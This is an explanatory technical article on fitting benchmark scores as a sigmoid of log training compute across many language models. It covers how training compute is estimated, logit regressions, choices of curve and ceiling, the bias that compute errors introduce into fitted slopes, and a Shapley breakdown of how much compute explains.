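# Fitting benchmark accuracy as a sigmoid of log training compute across many language models

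## Benchmark scores, training compute and the S-shaped curve

Large language models trained with more compute tend to score higher on tests. To see how closely scores track compute, researchers collect test scores for many models from many developers, plot them against training compute, and fit a single S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the points. The practice dates from 2020, when the first such forecasts used results from OpenAI's GPT-3. The fitted curve gives a rough estimate of how much a larger training run would raise scores. It also helps identify developers whose models score unusually high or low for their training compute.

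### What goes on the two axes

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing earns about 25%, which is called the chance level. GPQA Diamond is a set of hard graduate-level science questions with four options each. The research group Epoch AI found that most models trained with fewer than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations struggled to score above chance on it. Some scored below chance because they mishandled the question format; Mistral 7B, a small model, scored 14%. Some researchers correct for guessing before fitting a curve. If the raw score is y and the chance level is c, the corrected score is (y − c)/(1 − c), so 40% on a four-option test becomes 20%.

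Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating point operations) that a developer spends on training a model. The count normally covers pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict text, and leaves out later stages such as instruction tuning. Where developers do not publish the figure, a rule of thumb supplies it:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word pieces, in the training run. The factor of 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, adding four more.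 *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its database, gives the same derivation, with an extra factor for runs that go through their data more than once.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches Meta's stated figure. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only part of its network, so N counts only the parameters in that part, called active parameters. DeepSeek-V2 has 21 billion active parameters and was trained on 8.1 trillion tokens, which gives 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations. N can also include or exclude embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. Kaplan's team left them out, but the 2022 Chinchilla study counted them, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this mismatch.

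Training compute, C, varies so much between models that researchers plot its base-10 logarithm, z = log₁₀ C. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models, and the one at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as the one at the 5th. The range keeps growing because, according to Epoch AI, the compute behind AI models has increased 4.4-fold a year since 2010. On a linear axis long enough to include Llama 3.1 405B, the older Llama 2 70B, at 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, would be about 2% of the way along, with most smaller models crowded close to it. On the logarithmic axis, Llama 3.1 405B is at 25.6 and Llama 2 70B is at 23.9, and each unit means ten times more compute.

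### One recipe, or everybody's models at once

A scaling law in the original sense comes from a controlled experiment. Kaplan and colleagues trained a range of models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, on one collection of web text and measured the loss, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. When they split the compute well between model size and data, the loss fell as a power law in compute with an exponent of about 0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11%. With the data and method held fixed, little besides scale could have produced the improvement.

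Among published models, the closest match to this is a model family, a set of models of different sizes that one developer trains with nearly the same recipe. Llama 2, for example, comes in 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the smallest and largest are one unit of log compute apart. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) write the standard scaling law with a separate slope and intercept for each family. Within a family, an overall capability measure that they derived from several benchmarks rose almost in a straight line with log compute, with an R² (explained below) above 0.9. However, a typical open family has only three to five sizes, which gives very few points for fitting a line.

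A pooled fit replaces the separate lines with a single curve for models from many developers and families. This provides many more points and a wider range of compute, but differences in data, design and later training now appear as scatter around the curve. On GPQA Diamond, for example, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33%, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at roughly 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V2, released eleven months later, scored 42% with about a twentieth of that compute. The GPT-4 estimate is uncertain, but even the low end of Epoch's range is eight times DeepSeek-V2's compute, so no curve that rises with compute can pass through both points.

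Pooling models can also distort the curve's slope, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. A fit on compute alone attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) shows this effect on a single capability scale built from 38 benchmarks. Capability rose with log compute at a slope of 0.22 across all models with known compute, but at an average of about 0.16 within four model families. A pooled slope is therefore a poor guide to what a developer would gain by increasing compute alone with today's methods.

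### The curve and its four numbers

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, write the sigmoid in a form general enough for most of the work in this area:

y = y₀ + L·σ(a + βz), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

They fit it to the upper edge of the scores at each level of compute, but the same formula serves for a curve through the middle of the points. The function σ climbs from 0 to 1, and the other symbols stretch and shift it:

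- The floor is y₀, the score that very small models approach. On a four-option test it should be near 0.25.
- The ceiling is y₀ + L, so L is the height of the climb. It cannot exceed 1 − y₀, since no model scores above 100%.
- The midpoint is the level of compute at which a model is halfway between floor and ceiling. It lies at z = −a/β. With β = 0.789 and a = −19.7, for instance, it falls at about 10²⁵ operations. Raising a slides the whole curve to the left, so that every score comes cheaper.
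- The slope parameter β sets how sharply the curve rises. Zhang and colleagues require it to be zero or more, which rules out a curve that falls as compute grows.

Set the floor to 0 and the ceiling to 1, and the curve becomes a straight line in disguise. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong, y/(1 − y). Putting y = σ(a + βz) into that ratio gives e^(a + βz). Taking the natural logarithm then leaves

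ln(y/(1 − y)) = a + βz

The left-hand side is the logit of the score. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds β to the logit, which multiplies the odds by e^β. If the floor or ceiling is different, the same holds once the score is rescaled so that the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 1.

Mertens and colleagues found a slope of β = 0.789 for MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, after correcting scores for guessing and allowing for developer and release date. Since e^0.789 is about 2.2, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by about 2.2. The resulting change in score depends a great deal on the model's starting score.

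| Score before | Odds before | Odds after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.12 | 10% |
| 30% | 0.43 | 0.94 | 49% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.20 | 69% |
| 70% | 2.33 | 5.14 | 84% |
| 90% | 9.00 | 19.81 | 95% |

With the same tenfold increase in compute, the model at 30% gains about 19 points and the model at 90% gains 5. Going from 90% to 99% on this slope would take about a thousand times the compute. A score that flattens near the top of a benchmark therefore doesn't by itself show that scaling has stopped improving models.

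The score rises with z at a rate of Lβσ(1 − σ). This rate is highest at the curve's midpoint, where σ is one half and the slope is Lβ/4. For β = 0.789 and L = 1, the maximum slope is about 20 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. With a 25% floor, L falls to 0.75 and the maximum slope to about 15 points. The formula also gives a lower bound on β for a published trend. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI reports a rise of around 12 points per tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ operations. If the curve runs from 25% to 100%, β must be at least 0.64 for the slope to reach 12 points.

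### Why a sigmoid, and how seriously to take it

A straight line in log compute would predict scores above 100% at high enough compute and below zero at low enough compute. A benchmark also mixes questions of different difficulty. Weak models fail nearly all of them, strong models pass nearly all, and in between, each improvement lets models answer more questions correctly. Ho and colleagues interpret the slope as reflecting how widely the difficulty of the tasks is spread, so a test whose questions are about equally hard should have a steep curve. They also note that faulty questions can keep the ceiling below 100%.

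That makes some kind of S-shaped curve plausible, but not specifically a sigmoid. When Ho and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a straight line cut off at 0 and 1, the fit was just as good, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the sigmoid. Their horizontal axis was estimated capability rather than compute, but the question of shape is the same. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) used a different formula in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, −log Q = A/C^α, where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are fitted constants. This curve is also S-shaped against log compute, but it is asymmetric, with its steepest point at an accuracy of about 37% instead of halfway up. For multiple-choice tests they had to add a floor, which they measured by averaging the scores of ten tiny models.

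The logistic sigmoid is a convenient description. Ruan and colleagues use it because earlier work had observed that shape in the data, not because a theory of training implies it. When accuracy y is near a ceiling of 1, the error rate 1 − y shrinks approximately as a power of compute, much as the loss does in the older scaling laws.

The choice of formula has little effect on the fitted curve in the middle of the data but a large effect at the ends. With a slope of 0.789, accuracy rises from 10% to 90% over 5.6 tenfold increases in training compute. The middle 90% of the models in Mertens and colleagues span a 1,321-fold range of compute, or 3.1 tenfold increases. Most of the models in a large collection can therefore cover little more than half of that rise, and the formula largely determines the rest of the curve, including its ceiling.

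### Scoring a fit

The usual measure of fit is R², or variance explained. Suppose three models score 30%, 50% and 70%, and the curve gives them 35%, 50% and 65%. The residuals, or actual scores minus fitted scores, are −5, 0 and 5 points, and their squares add up to 50. The squared distances of the three scores from their average add up to 800. R² is 1 − 50/800, or 0.94, so the curve accounts for 94% of the variance in scores. If the models had scored 45%, 50% and 55% with the same residuals, R² would have been 1 − 50/50, or zero. With errors of the same size, R² is therefore lower when the models' scores are closer together. R² also depends on whether a study computes it on raw scores or on logits, which stretch out differences near 0% and 100%.

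Root mean squared error (RMSE) avoids the first problem because it has the same units as the score. It is the square root of the average squared error, which is 4.1 points in both cases for the residuals above. Squaring gives large errors extra weight. For example, errors of 1, 1 and 10 points have an average of 4 but an RMSE of 5.8.

Neither number is good evidence of how well the curve forecasts if it was calculated on the same models used to fit the curve. To test forecasts, researchers run a backtest, in which they fit the curve to some existing models and check it on others they have held out. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted a sigmoid to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted the first two and tested on the third, and so on. Their curves,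 which used log compute as the input and assumed a ceiling of 1, had an RMSE of 0.102 over six benchmarks, or about ten percentage points. Ruan and colleagues divided their models by compute instead, to test extrapolation beyond the range of compute in the fit. They fitted 47 models that used no more compute than Llama 2 7B and tested on 30 that used more.

Three questions remain about pooled fits. The first is how much of the variation in scores compute explains when one curve is fitted to models from different developers. The second is whether scores track compute much more closely on some benchmarks than on others. The third is how large the errors are on models left out of the fit, especially models larger or newer than any included in it.

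## Estimating compute and fitting the curve

Anyone with access to a model can measure its benchmark score, but only the developer can see its training compute directly, and many developers don't publish it. When they don't, researchers estimate it from whatever details are public, and errors in those estimates carry over into the fitted curve.

### Reconstructing a training run

The rule C ≈ 6 × N × D works when the developer has disclosed the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D). The other common method, a hardware estimate, multiplies chip-hours by each chip's peak speed and by utilization, the fraction of peak speed that training reaches. Epoch AI puts utilization at around 30–50% for large runs. It prefers to count operations where it can, because a hardware estimate usually involves guessing utilization.

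Training compute for Llama 2 70B can be estimated with both methods. Meta reported 1.72 million hours on A100 chips, which have a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, so the total at 40% utilization is 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The estimate from the model's 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens is 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The estimates for Llama 3 70B are further apart, at 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the token count and 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP from chip-hours at an assumed 43% utilization. Epoch AI records their geometric mean, which is the midpoint on a logarithmic axis.

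| Model | From parameters and tokens | From hardware or spending | Recorded figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | 7.7 × 10²³ | 8.1 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 9.8 × 10²⁴ | 7.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Mistral Large | – | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| GLM-4 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ (size guessed) | – | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4 | – | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

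The last three rows are much less certain. The Mistral Large estimate starts from a press report that the French company Mistral had spent less than 20 million euros on training. At €1.90 per hour for an H100 chip and 30% utilization, 20 million euros buys 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer of GLM-4, said it used ten trillion tokens but didn't give the model's size. Epoch AI's figure relies on an unsourced guess of 200 billion parameters, and its notes allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The GPT-4 estimate comes from secondhand reports about hardware and training time, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵.

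These ranges are wide compared with the effect researchers are trying to measure. On GPQA Diamond, where scores rise by about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, GPT-4's range corresponds to a difference of about 9 points and GLM-4's to about 24.

Some models have no obvious compute total even when their training details are known. Google trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to imitate the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, so one could argue that the larger model's compute should be included. Fine-tuned models raise a similar question. Mertens and colleagues generally give a fine-tuned model the token count of its base model, and 211 base models account for 770 entries on the leaderboard they used. Many points in their fit therefore have the same compute estimate as other points, and the data contain far fewer distinct training runs than models.

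### Frontier models with no public figure

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It gave compute figures for 25 of them. The other eight were three video generators and five language models: GPT-4.1, o1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Seven of the 25 compute figures, including those for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cannot be used to fit a benchmark curve because Epoch AI estimated them from benchmark scores. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI fits a sigmoid for each benchmark to models with known compute, finds the compute at which the curve reaches the undisclosed model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. Using these estimates in a new fit would be circular, since a model with an unusually high score would automatically get a high compute figure and land near the curve. Epoch AI says that such analyses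 should exclude them. Two more figures, for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Mistral Large 2, rest partly on benchmark scores, which leaves at most 16 usable figures.

Epoch AI also tested this method on models whose compute it already knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method gives higher compute estimates to models with higher scores, so its estimate for DeepSeek-V2, which scores unusually well for its compute, was 4.6 times too high.

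Compute figures are missing mostly for models from the best-known developers. In Epoch AI's table of GPQA Diamond results, which runs to October 2024, 20 of the 48 models have a compute figure. Of the 21 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini line, only GPT-4 has one.

Disclosure has since worsened. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of their most resource-intensive models. Stanford HAI also reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI companies disclose, fell from 58 to 40 in 2025. As of mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

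Researchers who want to include closed models have to rely on estimates of their training compute. Mertens and colleagues took parameter and token estimates for 16 models from the website LifeArchitect.ai. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP, about 60 times Epoch AI's 6.4 × 10²⁵, which was itself inferred from benchmark scores. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B by the higher figure, but only about 80 times as much by the lower one. Because these inputs were uncertain, Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 16 models, and their qualitative conclusions did not change.

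### Why reasoning models are usually left out

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 work through a problem at length before answering, so their scores depend on the compute used to answer as well as on training compute. Mertens and colleagues had no data on that extra compute, so they excluded ten reasoning models. When they added these models back, training compute explained the same share of the variation across all models, but progress among the top models looked less dependent on scale. Epoch AI likewise doesn't infer reasoning models' training compute from their scores, because the relationship between the two may differ for these models.

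On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 70% and GPT-4o scored 49%. Epoch AI thinks that o1 was probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If the two models had the same pretraining compute, a curve fitted to pretraining compute alone would give them the same accuracy, so it could not explain the 21-point difference.

Most pooled fits leave out the compute used for reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches these models to reason. Pimpale and colleagues count only pretraining compute and warn that their forecasts may be too low as a result. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits sigmoids to reinforcement learning itself, but its horizontal axis shows the compute spent on that stage, and the points come from successive moments in a single run.

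### Correcting for models trained on extra data

Developers often train a small model on far more text than is optimal for the training compute, because small models are cheaper to run. Such a model is weaker than one that used the same compute optimally. To correct for this, Pimpale and colleagues use a method from David Owen's 2024 study of benchmark predictability, which replaces each model's compute with the smallest amount that should give the same loss.

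The correction uses a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in the 2022 Chinchilla study:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having limited data. Let l be the sum of these two terms, or L − E. Many combinations of N and D give the same l, and the cheapest is the one with the smallest product N × D. At that point, raising N by 1% must reduce the loss as much as raising D by 1%, since both cost the same. That requires αA/N^α = βB/D^β, and solving gives

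N_opt = [A(α+β)/(βl)]^(1/α)

D_opt = [B(α+β)/(αl)]^(1/β)

The corrected compute is 6 × N_opt × D_opt.

Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, so its raw compute is 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Hoffmann's constants are A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these, the parameter term is 0.175 and the data term 0.084, so l is 0.259. The model that reaches that loss with the least compute would have about 26 billion parameters and 2.3 trillion tokens, and would take 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The correction therefore halves the model's compute and moves it 0.3 units to the left.

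The correction changes the compute estimates for larger models much less. Llama 2 70B goes from 8.4 × 10²³ to 7.5 × 10²³, and Llama 3.1 405B from 3.8 × 10²⁵ to 3.3 × 10²⁵. The ratio of Llama 3.1 405B's compute to Llama 3 8B's therefore rises from 53 to 92, which lowers the slope between them by about an eighth.

The correction doesn't necessarily bring models closer to a common curve. Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B had similar raw compute, but Llama 3 8B scored 30% on GPQA Diamond and Llama 2 70B scored 25%. After the correction, Llama 3 8B has about half the compute of Llama 2 70B, which makes its higher score harder to explain. The formula counts tokens from every developer's datasets equally, but Meta had nine months between the two releases to improve its data and methods.

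The result also depends on Hoffmann's constants, which a later replication revised, as Pimpale and colleagues note. With the original values, the model that needs the least compute in the Llama 3 8B example is trained on nearly 90 tokens per parameter, far more than the 20 or so that people usually quote from the Chinchilla study. The correction also needs N and D separately, but a hardware estimate like the one for GPT-4 gives only total compute, so researchers would have to guess how it was divided between the two.

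### Choosing what to fit

The usual way to fit a curve is least squares, which picks the constants that minimize the sum of squared residuals. The residuals can be measured in scores or in logits. The difference between 50% and 51% is 0.04 on the logit scale, but the difference between 2% and 3% is 0.42. After squaring, a one-point miss near the bottom counts about a hundred times as much as one in the middle. A fit on logits therefore depends heavily on the weakest models (and on the strongest, if any score close to 100%), while a fit on scores depends more on models in the middle.

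The logit is also undefined for scores of zero or less, which models get after correction for guessing if they do no better than chance. Of the 20 models with compute figures in Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond table, four scored at or below the 25% expected from guessing. A researcher working in logits has to drop them or assign them an arbitrary small positive score. Dropping them biases the fit, because it removes weak models that guessed badly while keeping those that happened to guess well.

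Logits are practical because they turn the fit into an ordinary linear regression, to which other explanatory variables are easy to add. Mertens and colleagues use them for this reason, and their regression includes developer and release period as well as log compute. They also fit a logistic curve directly to the scores. The coefficients printed with that curve would give a model trained with 10²² FLOP a score of about 95%, so compute must be in some other unit there, and the slope can't be compared with the 0.789 from their regression.

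Another choice is whether to fit all the models or only the best. Pimpale and colleagues are interested in the strongest models, so when they predict scores directly from compute, they keep a model only if no other model scored higher with less compute. Of the 20 GPQA Diamond models, five meet that rule: Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek-V2, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 405B. The resulting curve runs along the top of the data and describes what the most efficient developers achieved. With so few points, a single lucky score or an underestimate of one model's compute can shift it. Zhang and colleagues instead trace the upper edge with quantile fitting.

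Pimpale and colleagues also fix the ceiling in advance. They set it at 1 for every benchmark except RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks on which a score of 1 matches the expert baseline. For RE-Bench they use 1.67, an average of the highest scores that its creators thought achievable. With the floor at 0, only two constants are left to estimate from the data.

### More flexible curves

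A sigmoid is symmetric, so it approaches its ceiling in the same way as it leaves its floor. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a more flexible family made of power laws joined by smooth bends, or breaks. With one break, the formula is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y can be an error rate and x training compute. The constant a is the limit that y approaches, b sets the overall height, c₀ is the initial slope on a log-log plot, and c₁ is the change in slope at the break. The break is at x = d, and a smaller f makes it sharper. When c₀ = 0 and c₁f = 1, the formula reduces to the sigmoid a + b/(1 + (x/d)^(1/f)), a logistic curve in log x that falls from a + b to a. The broken power law has six constants instead of the sigmoid's four, and the extra two allow an initial slope and an asymmetric bend.

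Caballero and colleagues compared how well different formulas extrapolated on 20 language tasks. Their broken power law was the most accurate on 75% of them, and no other formula came first on more than 10%. A generalized sigmoid with an extra constant for asymmetry didn't come first on any. Only half of the tasks were benchmark tasks, though, and on those the broken power law came first on seven out of ten. Each data series also came from one model design trained on increasing amounts of data, so the points lay much closer to a smooth curve than they would in a pooled fit. With models from many developers, the broken power law's six constants could easily end up fitting the differences between developers.

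Mertens and colleagues ran into this limit with a much smaller extension, a single constant for asymmetry added to the logistic curve. Even with 809 models, they found their data "not rich enough to fit all parameters jointly". They set the constant by hand to 0.7 and then 1.2, on either side of the symmetric value of 1, and their main results hardly changed. This makes their estimate of how much variation compute explains within the data more credible, but it also means the data can't show which curve to use outside their range.

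A flexible curve doesn't help predict a bend that hasn't happened yet. In one experiment, Caballero and colleagues trained models to add four-digit numbers. Performance began to improve much faster at a dataset size of about 415, but they could extrapolate it accurately only when they included points from training runs with a dataset size of at least 720. Most methods also produce a single best curve and don't show how many others would fit about as well. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) instead gives a range of plausible continuations.

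### Why the ceiling is hard to estimate

The ceiling has little effect on the lower part of a sigmoid. Let x be the number of tenfold increases in compute above some starting point, and compare σ(−2 + 0.8x), which has a ceiling of 100%, with 0.6·σ(−1.397 + 0.929x), which has a ceiling of 60%.

| x | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 60% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.9% | 11.9% | 0.0 |
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% | 0.0 |
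| 2 | 40.1% | 36.8% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 59.9% | 48.0% | 11.8 |
| 4 | 76.9% | 54.6% | 22.2 |

A steeper slope and an earlier midpoint almost exactly offset the lower ceiling between x = 0 and x = 1. Data at lower compute doesn't help tell the two curves apart either, since they differ by less than half a point at x = −1. At x = 2, the gap is 3.3 points. If individual models scatter around the curve by about 10 points, it would take roughly 37 models at that level of compute for the gap to be twice the standard error of their average. Yet the curves' forecasts differ greatly for a model with a hundred times more compute.

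The problem shows up even in single training runs, where differences between developers can't affect the results. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits reinforcement learning results with a sigmoid whose ceiling is a free parameter and with a straight line in log compute, which has no ceiling. Both describe the observed range well.

Fixing the ceiling at 100% makes a fit more stable, but the stability comes from the assumption. If the true ceiling in the example were 60%, a researcher who fixed it at 100% would get a nearly perfect fit up to x = 1 but overestimate the score by 22 points at x = 4. It is better to estimate the ceiling separately, for example by checking how many of a benchmark's questions have wrong answers in the key. Otherwise, researchers can't estimate the ceiling until some models score close to it.

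### How errors in compute flatten the slope

Random errors in the scores make the fitted line less certain but don't bias its slope, whereas random errors in compute make the line too flat. Models with the highest recorded compute tend to have figures that are too high, so on average they score worse than their recorded compute would suggest. Models with the lowest recorded compute tend to have figures that are too low, so on average they score better.

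If the logit of the score is a straight line in true log compute with slope β, and the errors are independent of true compute and of the scores, least squares will on average give a slope of

β × (1 − variance of the errors / variance of recorded log compute)

Epoch AI grades its compute estimates by confidence, with 90% intervals of a factor of 3 either way for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. If the errors follow a normal distribution in log compute, their standard deviations are about 0.29, 0.61 and 0.91 log10 units. The middle 90% of models in Mertens and colleagues span a 1,321-fold range of recorded compute, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.95. With that spread, the fitted slope would be 91% of the true one if every estimate were "confident", 59% if every one were "likely" and 9% if every one were "speculative". In the "speculative"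 case, nearly all the recorded variation in compute would be error.

Real collections mix estimates of different grades, and many compute estimates for open models are more accurate than the "confident" grade implies. But the same errors reduce the fitted slope more when the models span a narrower range of compute. The 20 GPQA Diamond models have a standard deviation of only about 0.58 units of log compute, so errors of the "confident" size would reduce the slope by a quarter.

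If all the estimates are too high by the same factor, the curve moves sideways without flattening. Errors also flatten the curve less when uncertain estimates are cautious best guesses, close to what is typical for similar models. Compute figures inferred from benchmark scores, by contrast, place models close to the curve and make the fit look better than it is.

In a straight-line fit on compute alone, the same factor that shrinks the slope also shrinks R². With errors of the "likely" size and the spread in Mertens and colleagues' data, a true R² of 0.80 would fall to about 0.47. Some of the scatter around a pooled curve therefore comes from errors in the compute estimates rather than real differences between models.

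## Regressions over hundreds of models: how much compute explains

Mertens and colleagues regressed the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on training compute, release period and developer. Compute accounts for 32% of the variance across all the models and 45% among those from ten major developers. All three factors together leave 47% of the variance unexplained in the full sample and 36% among the major developers. The paper also estimates that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, but that figure comes from breaking down the scores of individual top models, and it relies on an estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute that is probably far too high.

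Most of the scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face ran until March 2025. It covered only open models and lacked several of the largest, so Mertens and colleagues added 87 models from the leaderboard of TIGER Lab, which created MMLU-Pro. Developers reported some of those scores themselves. The Hugging Face leaderboard also doesn't list training token counts, so the team collected them by hand from model pages and release papers.

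### The equation, with two models put through it

The regression makes the logit of the score a straight line in log compute, and shifts the line up or down for each release period and developer:

logit(y) = −21.10 + 0.789 × log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + residual

Here y is the score after correction for guessing, with a chance level of 10%. For example, the 75.9% that DeepSeek (2024) reported for its V3 model becomes 73.2%. The three release periods end in September 2023 (effect of zero), June 2024 (+0.702) and March 2025 (+0.692). Ten developers each have their own effect: DeepSeek, Qwen, Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, 01.AI and Nvidia. Other developers fall into three groups by the average training compute of their models, and the group with the lowest average is the zero point.

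The coefficients are enough to work out what the equation predicts for any model. These are the top scorers of the first and last periods:

| | Llama 2 70B | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Log compute | 23.9 | 27.6 |
| Constant | −21.100 | −21.100 |
| Compute (0.789 × log compute) | +18.857 | +21.776 |
| Release period | 0 | +0.692 |
| Developer | +0.535 | +0.805 |
| Predicted logit | −1.708 | +2.173 |
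| Predicted score | 15% | 90% |
| Actual score | 30% | 85% |
| Residual, in logits | +0.87 | −0.47 |

Llama 2 70B scored twice what the equation predicts for it, or about what the equation predicts for a model trained with 13 times the compute. GPT-4.5 scored slightly below its prediction, but on the logit scale a 5-point miss near the top of the accuracy range is more than half as large as a 15-point miss near the bottom.

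Misses of this size are common in the data. After adjusting for developer and period, a major-developer model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. With the slope of 0.789, a factor of 41 in compute corresponds to 1.27 logits. If the equation predicts 50% for both models, the less efficient one would score 35% and the more efficient one 65%.

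The slope is also fairly uncertain. Its standard error is 0.192, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.41 to 1.17, and a tenfold increase in compute could multiply the odds of a correct answer by 1.5 to 3.2. Mertens and colleagues checked whether the slope changed over time and got 0.64, 0.77 and 0.80 for the three periods, but these differences are well within the statistical uncertainty.

### From coefficients to compute factors

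Adding a constant to the logit has the same effect as multiplying compute by some factor M. For the last release period, M has to satisfy

0.789 × log₁₀(M × C) = 0.789 × log₁₀ C + 0.692

so log₁₀ M = 0.692/0.789 = 0.877, and M is 7.5. A developer in the first period would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match a score from the last period. Mertens and colleagues call this shared algorithmic progress, since it applies to all developers alike.

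The factor of 7.5 is less reliable than it looks. The middle period's coefficient gives a factor of 7.8, so by this measure there was no further progress after the middle period. Among the major developers alone, the factor is 10^(0.307/0.885), or 2.2, and the period coefficient isn't clearly different from zero. Part of the larger figure may come from fine-tuned models. When a small developer fine-tunes Llama 3, the regression can't attribute the better base model to Meta, so the improvement shows up as a period effect.

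By the same conversion, DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute as the small developers do, and Microsoft gets 60.5 times as much. The effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are positive but only slightly larger than their standard errors, so it is unclear whether these three are more efficient than the small developers.

Each of these factors has the slope in the denominator of an exponent, so if errors in the compute estimates have flattened the slope, the factors are too big. With a slope of 1.0 instead of 0.789, the factor of 7.5 would be 4.9.

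### Dividing up the variance

Compute's share of R² is hard to define because the explanatory variables overlap. Suppose compute alone explains 40% of the variance, developer alone explains 30%, and the two together explain 50%. If compute enters the regression first, it accounts for 40 points and developer adds 10. If developer enters first, it accounts for 30 and compute adds 20. A Shapley decomposition averages each variable's contribution over the possible orders, giving compute 30 points and developer 20, for the same total of 50.

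With three variables there are six orders. Writing C for compute, T for release period and D for developer, compute's share is

⅓·R²(C) + ⅙·[R²(C,T) − R²(T)] + ⅙·[R²(C,D) − R²(D)] + ⅓·[R²(C,T,D) − R²(T,D)]

Lloyd Shapley proposed the idea in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players. Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, trace its use in regression to Lindeman, Merenda and Gold in 1980, and note that researchers in other fields have since rediscovered it several times under other names. Huettner and Sunder (2012), in *Axiomatic arguments for decomposing goodness of fit*, defend it by proving that it is the only rule under which the shares add up to the full R², a variable never loses share by contributing more, and interchangeable variables get equal shares.

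That makes it a fair way to divide the overlap, but it doesn't show causation. If a developer's models are good because they are big, the method still attributes part of their performance to the developer.

The regression gives the following results in the four samples that Mertens and colleagues tried:

| Sample | Models | Slope | R² | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 0.789 | 0.526 | 47% |
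| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 | 0.637 | 36% |
| Major developers, smaller half by compute | 61 | 1.096 | 0.683 | 32% |
| Major developers, larger half by compute | 61 | 0.467 | 0.614 | 39% |

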